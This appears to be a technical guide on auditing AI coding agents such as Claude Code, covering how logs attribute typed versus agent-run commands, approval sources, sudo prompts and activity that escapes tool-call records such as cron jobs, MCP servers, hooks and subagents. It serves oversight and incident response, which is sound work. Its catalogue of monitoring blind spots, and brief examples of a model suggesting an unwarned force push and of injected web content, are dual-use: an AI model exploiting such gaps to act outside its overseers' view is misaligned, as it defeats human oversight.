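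The transcript is the better place to look for typed commands. *Message Types in Claude Code Transcripts*, the documentation of a program that converts transcripts into web pages, explains how Claude Code stores both typed commands and those initiated by the agent. A command initiated by the agent appears in an assistant entry as a `tool_use` item with the tool call's identifier. A typed command appears as text in a user entry, inside a `bash-input` tag. Its output is in a `bash-stdout` tag, and any error output is in a `bash-stderr` tag. None of these has a tool identifier, so matching the transcript to the telemetry by identifier will miss typed commands.

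An entry labeled "user" does not always record something the user did. *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line* points out that Claude Code also stores tool results in user entries. A reader who assumes that every user entry came from the developer would attribute the output of the agent's test run to her. Searching for the `bash-input` tag is a better way to find typed commands, though the tag may change between versions.

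If the developer runs the tests in a separate terminal and pastes the output into her prompt, the transcript contains her message but no separate entry for the command. She may also have edited the output before sending it. A `bash-stdout` entry is better evidence because Claude Code captured the output itself.

Timing can also mislead a reader. If the developer types a shell command while Claude is working, Claude Code holds the command until the turn ends and then runs it. If she types `! git push` at 14:02 and the agent creates another commit before finishing at 14:09, the push includes a commit that did not exist when she decided to push. An investigator who knows only when the push ran could wrongly conclude that she had seen the agent's final changes and chosen to send them.

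The user can also move a long typed command to the background with Ctrl+B. Claude Code writes a background command's output to a file that Claude can open with its `Read` tool. The tool log could then contain an entry for reading the output, even though it has none for the command itself.

Starting a skill by typing its name also bypasses the tool hooks. A skill is a stored set of instructions that the user can start by name, for example with `/deploy staging`. A `PreToolUse` hook can record a skill that Claude starts through a tool call, but it does not run for a skill that the user types. Anthropic provides the `UserPromptExpansion` hook for this case. Some skills contain shell commands that Claude Code runs while it prepares the instructions. The `UserPromptSubmit` hook receives the line as the user typed it, without the expanded skill, so its entry would contain `/deploy staging` but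 not those commands. An investigator would need the version of the skill file from that day to identify them.

A company can sometimes record the effect of a typed command without recording the command. Claude Code's `FileChanged` hook runs when any program changes a file on a watch list. If the list includes `.env`, a settings file that often holds passwords, the hook runs whether Claude edits the file or the developer overwrites it from another window. The change alone does not show who made it, and the administrator has to name the files in advance.

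### Who wrote the command and who ran it

The developer may also run a command that the model wrote. claudefa.st's *Claude Code Interactive Mode* recommends shell mode when Claude has suggested a command and the user wants to run a modified version. A log of tool calls mainly records a command's executor (whoever caused it to run) rather than its author (whoever composed its text).

| What happened | Author | Executor | Expected in a log of tool calls? |
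|---|---|---|---|
| The model makes a tool call for `npm test` | Model | Agent | Yes |
| The developer writes "run exactly `git push origin main`" and the model does so | Developer | Agent | Yes |
| The developer types `! git push` | Developer | Developer | Usually not |
| The model suggests a command and the developer pastes it after `!` | Model | Developer | Usually not |

Suppose the shared repository rejects the developer's push because a teammate has pushed first. The model suggests `git push --force origin main`, which replaces the shared version with the developer's own and can discard the teammate's work. The developer copies the command into shell mode and runs it, and the next day the teammate's changes are gone.

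A log of agent-initiated commands has no entry for the forced push. If a system-level record shows that the command ran under the developer's account, an investigator may conclude that she devised it herself. The transcript shows that she ran a command the model had written. The model's suggestion is in an assistant entry, and the same text appears a moment later in a `bash-input` tag. From the transcript, the company may decide that she should have known better, but it may also want to find out why the model recommended a forced push without a warning.

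If she had changed `--force` to `--force-with-lease`, which normally refuses to overwrite work she has not fetched, she and the model would both be authors. Comparing her command with the model's suggestion would then show what she added.

Thousands of developers type `git push` every day, so if the agent suggested it and the user ran it, that is weak evidence of who thought of it. A match on a 200-character command with an unusual file path is much stronger evidence. The transcript is unlikely to show whether the user pasted or retyped the command, because pasting a line that begins with an exclamation mark into an empty prompt has the same effect as typing it. If the user pasted the command into a separate terminal, the transcript shows only the suggestion, which doesn't prove that anyone ran it.

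Similarly, an entry that seems to come from a person may have come from a program or the model. In oh-my-pi, another program can send a shell command to the agent program, and according to *Bash tool runtime*, that command takes the same path as commands from the keyboard. A log that labelled everything on this path "typed by user" would sometimes be wrong. Anthropic lists several cases in which Claude Code's `UserPromptSubmit` hook runs without anyone typing, such as when a scheduled task starts or a background subagent reports back. Claude Code can also suggest the next prompt, in which case the model writes the words and the user accepts them with Tab and sends them with Enter.

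A log used to decide who was responsible for a command therefore needs separate fields for author and executor, and it should allow "unknown" in either. The executor is usually easier to establish, because the agent program can record which path the command took. Establishing the author often requires comparing the command with the conversation, so most of the evidence of authorship is lost when Claude Code deletes the transcript.

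### Whether a company should record typed commands

Employee privacy is one reason to leave typed commands out of the log. A developer may accept that her employer logs what the agent does and still object to a record of everything she types. When someone turns on the setting for typed commands in pi-yaml-hooks, the package prints a warning that hooks in trusted projects can see the full text, block the command or send its content elsewhere. The warning lists those projects and advises users to turn the setting on only if they trust every hook in them. Besides the employer, anyone who can change a trusted project's hooks could collect what other people type.

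Typed commands may also contain secrets. A developer testing a connection might include a password or access key in a command, and she probably has credentials that the model doesn't. A central log would copy the secret to a database where more people could read it, perhaps for years.

Leaving the command out of the audit log does not keep the secret private, because in shell mode Claude Code has already added the command and its output to the conversation, which it stores on disk and sends to the model. A `UserPromptSubmit` hook can stop a prompt from reaching Claude, but the text can remain in the transcript and the prompt history. Anthropic therefore warns that a blocking hook can't be relied on to keep a secret off the disk. Secrecy is a good reason to limit the number of copies and readers, but it is a weaker reason to omit shell-prefix commands from the log than to omit commands typed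 in a separate terminal, which may never have entered the conversation.

There is also a case for logging only agent-initiated commands, because a researcher can then count entries and draw conclusions about agents. Elastic's comparison of file reads and shell commands would be harder to interpret if some of the shell commands had come from people. Labeling each entry with its source solves most of this problem, because the researcher can filter out typed commands, but only if every stage between the hook and the database preserves the label.

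Incident responders have the best reason to want typed commands in the log. In the example session, `git push` changed the team's shared repository, and a reconstruction without it could start from the wrong version of the code. A typed command can also influence what the agent does next. If the developer types `! curl` followed by a web address, the page's content enters the conversation, including any instructions an attacker has planted. If the log omits the command, the responder might search the agent's file reads and web requests for the source of the attack and find nothing.

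Without entries for the commands a user types, it is harder to establish who ran a command. If a command ran on the machine but isn't in the agent's log, the developer may have typed it, or the agent may have run it and a hook with a faulty filter failed to record it. A colleague can conclude that the developer typed it only if the log reliably covers the agent's commands. A labelled entry for each typed command would give the company direct evidence. That evidence could protect the developer as easily as implicate her, for instance by showing that she typed only `git status` at the time.

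On balance, the arguments favour recording shell-prefix commands, with a label and with the employees' knowledge. The agent program already stores many of these commands, and their output can affect the agent's later actions. These reasons do not apply to a terminal pane or a separate terminal, where the developer may be doing work unrelated to the agent. A company that wants to record those should decide that separately and give its staff other reasons for doing so.

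A company that finds the full text too intrusive can record less, as Claude Code's telemetry does with prompts by default. A logging script for typed commands could save the time, the session and the `user-bash` identifier, but not the command itself. The colleague investigating the outage would then know that the developer ran something at 14:09, but not whether it was `git status` or `git push`. She could ask the developer, or check the transcript if it still exists.

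Whichever option the company chooses, it should state in writing which of the three places the log covers. If the log includes shell-prefix commands but nothing from the terminal pane, a reader who finds no typed `git push` can conclude only that the developer probably did not run it from the agent's input box.

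## Passwords, approvals and the identity in the log

In action 3, the model makes a tool call to restart a service with `sudo`. Before the service restarts, the developer may have to respond to two prompts, one from Claude Code to approve the tool call and one from `sudo` for her password. The prompts can appear seconds apart, and she may remember them as one step. Her colleague has to keep them separate, because Claude Code records only the response to its own prompt.

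### Two prompts for one command

Suppose the command is `sudo systemctl restart web`, where `systemctl` is the Linux program that starts and stops services, and the developer's machine shows `sudo`'s request in a dialog window. A constructed timeline might look like this:

| Time | What happens | Claude Code's telemetry | `sudo`'s own log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:20:01 | The developer chooses "Yes" at the approval prompt | `tool_decision`: accept, `user_temporary` | No entry |
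| 14:20:02 | `sudo` asks for her password | No entry | No entry |
| 14:20:09 | She enters it, and `sudo` starts `systemctl` | No entry | Account, folder and command |
| 14:20:11 | The command finishes | `tool_result`: success, about 10 seconds | No outcome by default |

Neither record contains the password or proves that anyone typed one. After a correct password, `sudo` doesn't prompt for it again for several minutes, usually for commands from the same terminal. An administrator can also allow certain commands to run without a password. In both cases `sudo` writes the same kind of entry as after a fresh password. The ten seconds in the result event include time spent waiting for the developer, so a long duration might mean that she was looking for her password or that the service was slow to restart.

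By default, `sudo` logs the command it starts but not what that command does afterwards. This hardly matters for `systemctl restart web`. But `sudo make install` might copy hundreds of files into system folders and still leave one entry, and `sudo bash` opens a shell with administrator rights in which a user can run any number of commands. Administrators can configure `sudo` to record the whole terminal session and, in newer versions, to log the programs that a command starts.

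A privilege prompt can also appear for a tool call that doesn't mention `sudo`. If the agent runs `make deploy` and the deployment script calls `sudo`, the developer approves `make deploy` and then enters her password for a command that the approval prompt didn't show her. `sudo`'s log is more useful here because it records that command.

If a developer starts Claude Code itself with `sudo`, the log has one entry for `claude`, and the agent's later commands run with administrator rights without another privilege prompt. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code will not start this way on Linux and macOS in `bypassPermissions`, the mode that skips nearly all approval prompts, unless it is inside a recognised sandbox.

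### What an approval value proves

The `source` field of a decision event has six possible values. In an interactive terminal session, they have these meanings:

| `source` | What happened | Did a person answer a prompt for this call? |
|---|---|---|
| `config` | Claude Code decided without asking, or the request for approval failed | No |
| `hook` | A hook returned the decision | Unknown |
| `user_temporary` | The user chose "Yes" for this call, or allowed file edits or reads for the rest of the session | Yes |
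| `user_permanent` | The user chose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule | Yes |
| `user_reject` | The user chose "No" | Yes |
| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the prompt | No, though a prompt appeared |

`config` is the value readers are most likely to misread. It covers decisions based on project settings, the user's own rules, company policy, command-line options and the permission mode. It also covers tools Claude Code treats as safe and permissions the user granted earlier in the session. The event doesn't record which of these applied. Anthropic's list includes the permission mode but doesn't mention automatic mode's classifier, so calls the classifier approved probably appear as `config` too.

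Suppose the developer approves the restart command on Monday by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again". Monday's event has the source `user_permanent`. On Thursday the agent runs the same command while she is at lunch, and that event has the source `config`. She approved the command on Monday, but she had no chance to notice that restarting the service on Thursday would interrupt a customer demonstration.

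An investigator can sometimes narrow down the cause of a `config` entry. An earlier `user_permanent` event for the same command points to a saved rule. Claude Code also logs an event when the permission mode changes that includes the old mode, the new mode and often the trigger. If the trigger is `exit_plan_mode`, the developer may have accepted a written plan and let Claude Code carry it out in automatic mode. In that case, she saw the plan but not the individual commands. The approval prompt for a shell command can also include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a single `user_temporary` event may come just before a long run of `config` events.

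The values mean something different in sessions that run without the interactive interface, either through the `-p` option or Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building Claude Code into other software. There, Claude Code repeats `user_permanent` or `user_temporary` for later calls that match an earlier choice, and it reports `user_reject` when a call matches a deny rule in the user's settings. Forty `user_permanent` events from an overnight job could therefore all result from one choice. The attribute `app.entrypoint` identifies how someone launched the session, but Claude Code omits it by default. A company that runs both kinds of session needs to turn it on so that people reading the log can tell which meanings apply.

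In logs from Claude Code versions before 2.1.216, `user_reject` does not always mean that a person refused. Those versions also reported it when the request for approval failed for technical reasons, such as an invalid reply from the program that was supposed to answer it. Newer versions report these failures as `config`.

When a decision event has the source `hook`, the log doesn't show how carefully the action was reviewed, if at all. A hook can answer for the user, so a company's script might forward the question to a supervisor and wait for a reply, or it might approve everything. Elastic's logging script approves every action. If a company copied that design in a Claude Code hook that returned "allow" before each tool call, most approval prompts would disappear and the decision events would have the source `hook`. To avoid this, a hook that only logs should return no decision.

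Even `user_temporary` proves only that someone chose "Yes". If the company has turned on tracing, the trace includes how long Claude Code waited for the decision. A half-second wait before a long command suggests that the developer didn't read it. The approval may not have come from her desk, because a user can connect a local session to Anthropic's website or mobile app and answer its prompts there.

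A company that wants a person to approve `sudo` commands can add an "ask" rule for them. Claude Code then asks for approval even in automatic mode and in `bypassPermissions`. In `dontAsk`, a mode for unattended work, it refuses to run the command. The rule checks the command that Claude requests, so it would not catch a `sudo` that runs inside `make deploy`.

### When the agent's shell has no terminal

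`sudo` normally reads the password from a terminal, but agent programs often run commands in a shell that doesn't have one. In *Regression*, a bug report on Cursor's user forum, the agent's command fails because "a terminal is required to read the password". The user expected Cursor to pause for the password, as it had in version 1.5. A user of Google's coding agent describes a similar fault in *Regression: AI Agent Terminal No Longer Accessible*. The command hangs or fails, and the user has to stop the agent's task and run the command in a separate terminal.

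That workaround can leave a misleading record. If the developer used it in action 3, the agent's log would show only a failed restart at 14:20, although the service would have restarted at 14:22, when she typed the command in another window. Her colleague could reasonably read the log and rule out the restart as a cause of the outage. The colleague could find the mistake by checking `sudo`'s log, which would have an entry for the successful command.

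Some agent programs let the user type in the agent's shell. In *Sudo not working (again!) in terminal (Cursor version 2.3.40)*, Cursor's staff call the sudo failure a known issue on Linux and suggest clicking a small arrow above the command to open an interactive terminal. According to a reply in *Agent won´t accept sudo pass anymore*, this doesn't help everyone, because the agent sometimes moves on too quickly. In *Cursor CLI shell interaction*, a user reports that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, detects the password request and lets the user enter the shell with Ctrl+F. The user and the agent then both contribute to one command, but the log may attribute all of it to the agent.

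Another solution is an askpass helper, a small program that prompts for the password in a window and passes it to `sudo`. A reply in *Agent Terminal*, also on Cursor's forum, gives instructions for writing one. The helper keeps the password out of the conversation and lets the command run as part of the tool call, so the agent's log can record the command's outcome.

`sudo`'s error message also mentions the `-S` option, which makes `sudo` read the password from standard input. If the agent wrote the password into a command that uses this option, Claude Code would store the password in the transcript and, with detail logging on, send it to the company's collector. Anyone who finds such an entry should treat the password as exposed and have the developer change it.

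The reply in *Agent won´t accept sudo pass anymore* recommends a rule that lets the user's account run named programs, such as the package installer `apt`, through `sudo` without a password. It advises keeping the list as short as possible. The rule removes the password prompt, and if Claude Code also approves the command by `config`, the command runs without anyone's involvement. Both logs would still list it under the developer's account. The rule can also permit more than it seems to, because `apt` runs each package's installation scripts with administrator rights. `sudo`'s log normally records only the `apt` command.

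`sudo` sometimes fails before it asks for a password. *Linux: sudo fails in manually opened integrated terminal* describes this in Cursor 3.1.15, in a terminal pane that the user had opened himself. The shell had the Linux "no new privileges" flag set, which prevents a process and everything it starts from gaining higher rights through programs such as `sudo`. The same command worked in an external terminal. With the flag set, `sudo` normally exits before it writes a log entry, so the failed attempt may appear only in the agent's log, or in neither log if the user typed the command.

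Claude Code's hooks have no terminal on macOS and Linux, so a logging script that calls `sudo` to write to a protected folder can't ask for a password there. If `sudo` needs a password and has no other way to get one, the script can't write the log entry.

### Dialogs and browser sign-in

Programs other than `sudo` can also prompt for privileges. Windows shows a User Account Control dialog when a program asks for administrator rights, and macOS has a similar window for a password or fingerprint. On a Linux desktop, a component named polkit can display a dialog when someone runs `systemctl restart web` without `sudo`. The restart then leaves no entry in `sudo`'s log, so an investigator who searches only for `sudo` would miss it, though polkit can write its own message to the system journal.

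The agent's log records the command that led to the dialog, but not the click or the password. On Windows, the program with higher rights usually runs in a separate window, and its output doesn't return to the agent's shell. The result event may then record success only because the program started, which is weak evidence that an installation or repair worked.

When a developer signs in through a browser, another organisation holds the main record of it. Suppose the agent runs `gh auth login`, which connects GitHub's command-line program to an account. The command opens a web page, the developer signs in and confirms, and GitHub gives the program an access token, which the program stores on her machine. The agent's log records the command and its outcome, while GitHub can record the sign-in under her account. The agent can use the stored token the next day without another prompt, and GitHub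 will again attribute the activity to her.

Claude Code creates an `auth` event when a user completes `/login` or `/logout`, so these events cover only the user's own sign-in to Claude Code. A search of them would not find the GitHub sign-in, even with telemetry working correctly.

### The account on each event

Anthropic says that Claude Code "doesn't act under a separate service account". A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. When a developer signs in with a Claude account, each event includes her email address, account identifiers and organisation. The email address on the event for `sudo systemctl restart web` therefore identifies the account used for the session, but it doesn't show whether the account's owner was present.

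Some sign-in methods provide no account name. If Claude Code uses an API key, or reaches the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry, the only standard identifiers are `user.id` and `session.id`. In these sessions, `user.id` is a random value that Claude Code generates on its first run and stores in a file in the user's home directory. If someone deletes the file, Claude Code generates an unrelated value on the next run. A developer who works in a container that her company rebuilds every morning could appear in the log as twenty different users in a month.

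The company can add a name through the `OTEL_RESOURCE_ATTRIBUTES` setting, either in managed settings or in a script that starts Claude Code. It has to set the value for each user, because a single value for a shared machine would put one person's name on everybody's work. Companies that use Anthropic's Claude apps gateway, which connects Claude Code to a company's own sign-in system, don't need this step. With the gateway, Claude Code adds the identity from that system automatically and ignores attempts to replace the `user` fields through `OTEL_RESOURCE_ATTRIBUTES`.

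A Claude account is also separate from an account on the computer. If a developer borrows a colleague's Claude sign-in, the telemetry records the colleague's email address, while `sudo`'s log records the developer's own username. The standard telemetry fields include neither the computer's name nor the operating system username, so an investigator needs another source to connect the two records. A company can provide that link in advance by adding the computer's name to the telemetry as a custom attribute, or by using a hook script such as Elastic's, which adds the user and the machine to each entry.

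### `sudo`'s log and the login identifier

On Linux, `sudo` usually sends its entries to the system log. Here are two constructed entries for the same restart, the first from the agent's shell and the second from a terminal in which the developer typed the command:

```
14:20:09 devbox sudo: dana : PWD=/home/dana/web ; USER=root ; COMMAND=/usr/bin/systemctl restart web
14:22:31 devbox sudo: dana : TTY=pts/3 ; PWD=/home/dana/web ; USER=root ; COMMAND=/usr/bin/systemctl restart web
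```

`dana` is the account that called `sudo`, and `root` is the administrator account that ran the command. The log adds a record from outside the agent program and covers commands from every terminal on the machine. It can also include failed attempts, such as repeated wrong passwords.

The entries differ only in the time and `TTY`, the name of the terminal. Any background script can produce an entry without a terminal, so a missing terminal doesn't prove that the agent ran the command. An agent whose shell has a terminal, as in Cursor's workaround, can produce an entry just like the second. To identify the agent's command reliably, an investigator has to match the `sudo` entry to a tool call with the same text on the same machine at about the same time. If `sudo` ran inside a script, the text won't match, and the investigator has to rely on the time or on a record of which process started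 which.

Linux's login identifier, which appears as `auid` in audit records, solves a different problem: when several administrators work on one server as root, it shows which of them logged in to run a given command. Linux sets it when a user logs in, and every process the user starts inherits it. It normally stays the same when a process changes to another account through `sudo`. In an audit record of the restart command, `uid` would be 0, for root, and `auid` would be 1000, the developer's account number.

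The agent program inherits this identifier too, because the developer started it from her login session. Its commands have the same `auid` as the ones she types, with or without `sudo`. The restarted web service may have no login identifier, because the system's service manager, not the developer's shell, starts it. An investigator could then trace the restart to her account, but not the service's later activity.

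A company can make these records more informative by running the agent under its own operating system account. If the developer logs in as usual and then uses `sudo` to start the agent under that account, the agent's commands will have the agent's `uid` and normally keep her `auid`. The `uid` then shows that a command came from the agent's account, and the `auid` shows whose login session it came from. `sudo` would also log any further request for administrator rights under the agent's account name. This setup takes more administration, because the developer and the agent need access to the same project files, and the agent's account needs its own credentials for services such as GitHub.

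## Actions that happen outside the tool call

In actions 4 and 5, a single tool call, `make deploy`, starts a script that changes a remote setting and schedules a job for two in the morning. Claude Code's telemetry has a decision event and a result event for the call, so the developer's colleague can tell that the command ran and reported success. Neither event records the script, the setting or the job.

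### One command, fifteen processes

A process is a running program, and one process can start others, known as its child processes. On Linux, this usually takes two steps. The parent makes a copy of itself (a "fork"), and the copy then loads a different program (an "exec"). The child inherits the parent's user account, working directory and environment variables, which are named values that programs can read. When the child finishes, the parent can collect its exit status, a number that is zero for success.

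To run a command, Claude Code starts a shell, the shell starts the program, and the program may start other programs. Each parent process normally collects the exit status of only its own children. Claude Code receives the shell's exit status and any text the processes printed, but no list of the programs that ran.

Suppose the agent runs `make test` in a project written in C. The program `make` looks up the steps for "test" in the project's Makefile and starts a process for each:

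| Process | Number | Entry in the log of tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| `make` | 1 | `make test` |
| Compiler | 12 | None |
| Test runner | 1 | None |
| Script that uploads the test report | 1 | None |

That makes 15 processes and one log entry. The count leaves out the shell and assumes that the other programs start nothing further, although real compilers often do. The log has every tool call, but if the colleague needs a record of each program that ran, it has only one of the 15. The upload script matters most to her because it sent data to another machine.

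Identical commands in the log can also represent different amounts of work. `make` skips steps whose input files haven't changed, so `make test` might start twelve compilers on the first run and only one after an edit to a single source file. The two entries would have the same command text, and the only clue to the difference would be the duration.

The outcome field describes the command as a whole. `make` normally stops with an error when a step fails, but a Makefile can mark steps whose failures `make` should ignore. If the upload step is marked this way, Claude Code records a success even when the upload fails.

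The transcript can show some of this, because `make` prints most commands before it runs them. The output of `make test` might list all twelve compiler commands and the name of the upload script. It would not show what the upload script did unless the script printed that too.

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes a general limit of records made inside an agent program. If a tool starts another process, touches a file that the tool call didn't mention or uses a library that contacts a server, the agent's trace may not show it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a monitor that records a successful "execute script" call while the script does something quite different from what the user asked for.

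Claude Code's log has similar gaps for other kinds of activity. Anthropic publishes a list of telemetry events but explicitly describes few of the gaps. A careful reader can infer most of them from what the list omits.

| Activity | What Claude Code's log shows | What it omits | Does Anthropic state the omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package install scripts and Git hooks | The command that triggered them | The scripts and what they changed | No |
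| Background and scheduled jobs | The tool call that led to the job | The job's later work | No |
| External tool servers | The call, its outcome and, with detail logging on, its arguments | The server's own work | No, though Wong and Chen describe it for remote servers |
| Scripts the agent program runs for itself | For hooks, the trigger, counts and duration | What the script did | Only that agent-based hooks create no subagent event |
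| Subagents | Their tool calls and a summary at the end | In standard result events, which subagent made the call | No, but the published field lists show it |
| Remote builds and cloud services | The local command or call | The steps on the remote machines | No, though Wong and Chen describe the general limit |

### Package install scripts and Git hooks

When the agent runs `npm install` to add a library, the packages it installs can include scripts that run during installation, for example to compile a component for the developer's type of computer. Whether they run depends on the package manager and its settings. The result event records the command and its outcome, but not the scripts. Current versions of npm normally hide the scripts' output, so the transcript may not mention them either.

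The project's `package-lock.json` file, in which npm lists the exact versions it installed, marks packages that have an install script. An investigator with the file from the day of the install can list the packages that might have run one, but she would have to read each script to find out what it was meant to do.

Git also has its own hooks, separate from the agent program's, which it runs at fixed points such as just before it creates a commit. Suppose the developer's team has a Git hook that reformats every changed file and adds the result to the commit. The agent edits three lines of `auth.ts` and runs `git commit`, and the commit contains forty changed lines. The log records the edit and the commit but not the reformatting. A reader could wrongly conclude that the model changed the other 37 lines without a record, when the team's formatter changed them.

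By default, Git keeps hooks in a folder that it doesn't copy when someone clones the repository, so the colleague may not find the hook in her own copy and would have to look on the developer's machine. Some teams store their hooks among the project files instead, where the version history shows which hook was in place on a given day.

### Jobs that outlive the session

Some commands start something else and then finish. If the agent runs `docker compose up -d` to start a test database, the command returns once the database's container is running, and the result event might record a success after four seconds. The database could then run for a week or crash a minute later, but Claude Code wouldn't log either unless the agent checked on it.

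When an agent uses `docker` to start a database in a container, the command sends a request to a service that was already running, and that service starts the container. Because the container isn't a child of the agent's shell, an investigator who traces the shell's child processes will find the `docker` command but not the database.

The job in action 5 has a similar break. The deployment script adds a line to the schedule of `cron`, a Linux service that starts programs at set times:

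```
0 2 * * *  /home/dana/web/scripts/cleanup.sh
```

If the model had added this line through a tool call, the log could contain the line's text. Because the script added it, the log contains only `make deploy`. At 2 a.m., `cron` runs `cleanup.sh` under the developer's account. This involves no tool call, and Claude Code may not be running at the time.

The asterisks mean that the job runs every night, so one log entry for `make deploy` could result in 365 runs in a year. Each run uses that night's version of the script. If a teammate edits `cleanup.sh` in November, the December runs will do something neither the agent nor the developer saw in October. The schedule also doesn't prove that a run happened, since `cron` normally skips a job if the machine is off at the time.

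Claude Code also has its own scheduled tasks, which differ from `cron` jobs. When one starts, Claude Code processes a prompt and the model makes tool calls, which the log records as usual. If the agent scheduled a job, you need to know which scheduler it used to tell whether to expect log entries.

A process can keep running after the original command ends, and a recorder that follows processes needs a rule for this case. Wong and Chen's ExecWeave, a program that combines an agent's own records with observations of the machine, doesn't fill in a made-up end time. This is the right choice for an audit record, because a made-up end time would suggest that the process had finished.

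### External tool servers

When the model calls a tool on an MCP server, Claude Code passes the request to a separate program and waits for the reply. Suppose a company's server has a tool named `create_invoice`, and the model calls it once with a customer number and an amount. The server writes to a database, emails the customer and updates the accounts. With detail logging on, Claude Code records the server's name, the tool's name, the arguments and whether the call succeeded, but it does not record the email.

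Claude Code starts a local MCP server as a child process, which stays running between calls and can do work that no call requested. Wong and Chen note that when a server is remote, evidence from the developer's machine can establish the call and the network connection but not what the tool did internally. The company has to get that information from whoever runs the server. Elastic found many little-used servers among its engineers, so many companies probably have no central record of what their servers do.

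Anthropic lists a separate telemetry event for when a server connects, disconnects or fails to connect. The event shows whether the server was available to the model at a certain time, but not whether the model used it.

A server can also ask the user a question during a call, such as whether to replace an existing invoice. Claude Code has a hook for the question, `Elicitation`, and one for the answer, `ElicitationResult`, but Anthropic's list has no telemetry event for either. The decision event for the call shows only that Claude Code allowed it to start. To record the user's answer, a company has to register those hooks or log the answer on the server.

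### Scripts that the agent program runs for itself

Claude Code runs an organisation's hooks without a request from the model. According to Anthropic, a hook can run a shell command, send data to a web address, call a tool on an MCP server, ask a model a question or start a subagent. A hook that runs a shell command can change files like any other program.

Hooks are commonly used to tidy a file after each edit. Suppose Claude edits `auth.ts`, and a `PostToolUse` hook then runs a program that reorders the file's imports. The tool events record Claude's edit. The hook events record that a hook ran after an edit, how long it took and whether it succeeded, but they don't list the lines it changed. An investigator would need the hook's script and the text of Claude's edit from the transcript to separate the two sets of changes.

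Claude Code doesn't wait for hooks that run in the background. A slow background hook could change a file several tool calls after the edit that triggered it. Someone reading the events in order might then attribute the change to the wrong tool call.

A hook that starts a subagent is easy to miss because, according to Anthropic, it creates no subagent event. This type of hook is experimental, and its subagent can read and search files before returning a decision. Claude Code still counts the hook's requests to the model in the "subagent" category of its token and cost totals, so a company could see subagent costs in a month with no subagent events.

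Claude Code also runs helper scripts outside tool calls. If a company's telemetry collector requires a sign-in token that expires, an administrator can supply a script to fetch a new one. Claude Code runs the script at startup and then, by default, every 29 minutes. Failures appear in the debug log, but Anthropic lists no event for a successful run. A security tool on the machine might therefore show a script contacting the company's sign-in server all day with no matching tool call. An investigator should check for this setting before treating the script as unexplained agent activity.

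Plugins, which are packages that add features to Claude Code, can include their own hooks. When a session starts, Claude Code creates an event for each enabled plugin that shows whether the plugin has hooks or MCP servers. Some plugins register hooks as functions that run inside Claude Code's process. These functions can act without starting another program, so an investigator who looks only at new processes would miss them.

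### Subagents

A subagent's tool calls pass through the agent program, as the main agent's do, so Claude Code can record them, but it is harder to work out which agent made each call.

Suppose the developer asks Claude to find out why a page loads slowly, and Claude starts three subagents that make 20 tool calls each. The log should contain the three calls that started the subagents and the 60 calls they made. Hook input and traces both identify the subagent. Traces also place its steps under the tool call that started it and identify the parent when one subagent starts another. Anthropic's list of fields for the standard result event doesn't include a subagent identifier. A company that collects only events can see that someone's session read `database.yml` but may not be able to tell which subagent did.

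When a subagent finishes, Claude Code creates an event with the subagent's type, its running time and the number of tool calls it made. An investigator can compare that count with the subagent's entries in the hook log. If the event records 20 calls and the log has 12, some entries are probably missing. The event also includes a token figure, but it covers only the subagent's last request to the model, so it is a poor measure of the subagent's total work.

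Each telemetry event has a `prompt.id` that links it to the developer's request. Anthropic describes this ID as covering all events until the next prompt, but subagents can run in the background. If the developer sends a new prompt while a subagent is still working on the old one, the subagent's later calls might appear under the new request. A company that relies on `prompt.id` should test this case on the version it runs.

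Operating system records may not show which agent took an action. Wong and Chen point out that a subagent can share a process with its parent, and that two agents can issue commands through the same program.

### Remote builds and cloud services

For the remote change in action 4, Claude Code's result event shows only that `make deploy` ended without an error. It doesn't include the setting's name, old value or new value unless they were part of the command. The colleague could look for them in the Makefile and the script, but she would need the versions that were on the developer's machine that day, which the developer may never have pushed to the shared repository.

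A local command often finishes long before the remote work it starts. If the agent runs `gh workflow run deploy.yml`, GitHub accepts a request to start an automated build, and the command returns within seconds. If the build fails ten minutes later, Claude Code's log would still show the command as successful, with no record of the failure. The developer's `git push` in action 2 could start a build in the same way.

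The log can also record a failure for a change that went through. Suppose the network connection drops after the remote service has changed the setting but before its reply arrives. The script reports an error, and Claude Code records a failure. If the agent tries again and succeeds, the log shows one failure and one success for a change that the service may have made twice.

Some large projects send their compile steps to shared machines. In the `make test` example, the twelve compilers would then run on those machines, and even a complete record of processes on the developer's machine would not include them. Wong and Chen make the same point about a hosted model. Records on the local machine can show that the agent program contacted the model, but not which processes ran in the provider's data centre.

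The remote service may keep its own record of the change, usually under the account whose access token the script used. That record might not identify the agent or the tool call.

### Trace context

Trace context can connect such separate records through the spans that make up a trace. According to *A^2E* (2026), which describes an auditing system for agents, a span represents one operation and has a start time, an end time, a status and some context. Related spans share a trace identifier, and each can point to the span that led to it.

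If a program passes these identifiers to the programs it starts, their spans can join the same trace. The identifiers travel in a short text in a standard format. A constructed example:

```
TRACEPARENT=00-7d1c0a94e2b84f6fa35e9b1207c6d8e1-5b2f8e91a4c07d36-01
```

The long middle part identifies the trace, and the shorter part after it identifies the parent span. For `make test`, the link works like this:

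1. Claude Code creates a span for the command and puts the identifiers in an environment variable named `TRACEPARENT`.
2. The shell inherits the variable and passes it to `make`, which passes it to the compilers, the test runner and the upload script.
3. The upload script reads the variable and creates its own span with the same trace identifier.
4. The script sends its span to the company's collector, which places it under the tool call.

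Steps 3 and 4 happen only if someone has written the upload script to do them. The compilers also inherit the variable, but ordinary compilers ignore it. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* documents the link only for commands that create their own spans. In this example, the trace would contain the `make test` command and the upload, but not the other 13 processes.

The link also requires tracing, which is off by default in Claude Code. Without tracing, the commands don't receive the variable. A company that sends its model requests through its own proxy server also has to set `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT` to 1.

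Step 4 is also difficult because Claude Code withholds its own exporter settings from the programs it starts, including shell commands, hooks and MCP servers. These settings, whose names begin with `OTEL_`, include the collector's address and any sign-in token for it. The upload script can therefore identify the trace it belongs to, but it doesn't have the address to send its span to. Withholding the settings also means that programs the agent runs don't automatically receive the company's telemetry token.

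Anthropic's solution is to set the values in the command itself. That works, but with detail logging on, the log would record the token along with the command. Giving the script its own configuration file is safer.

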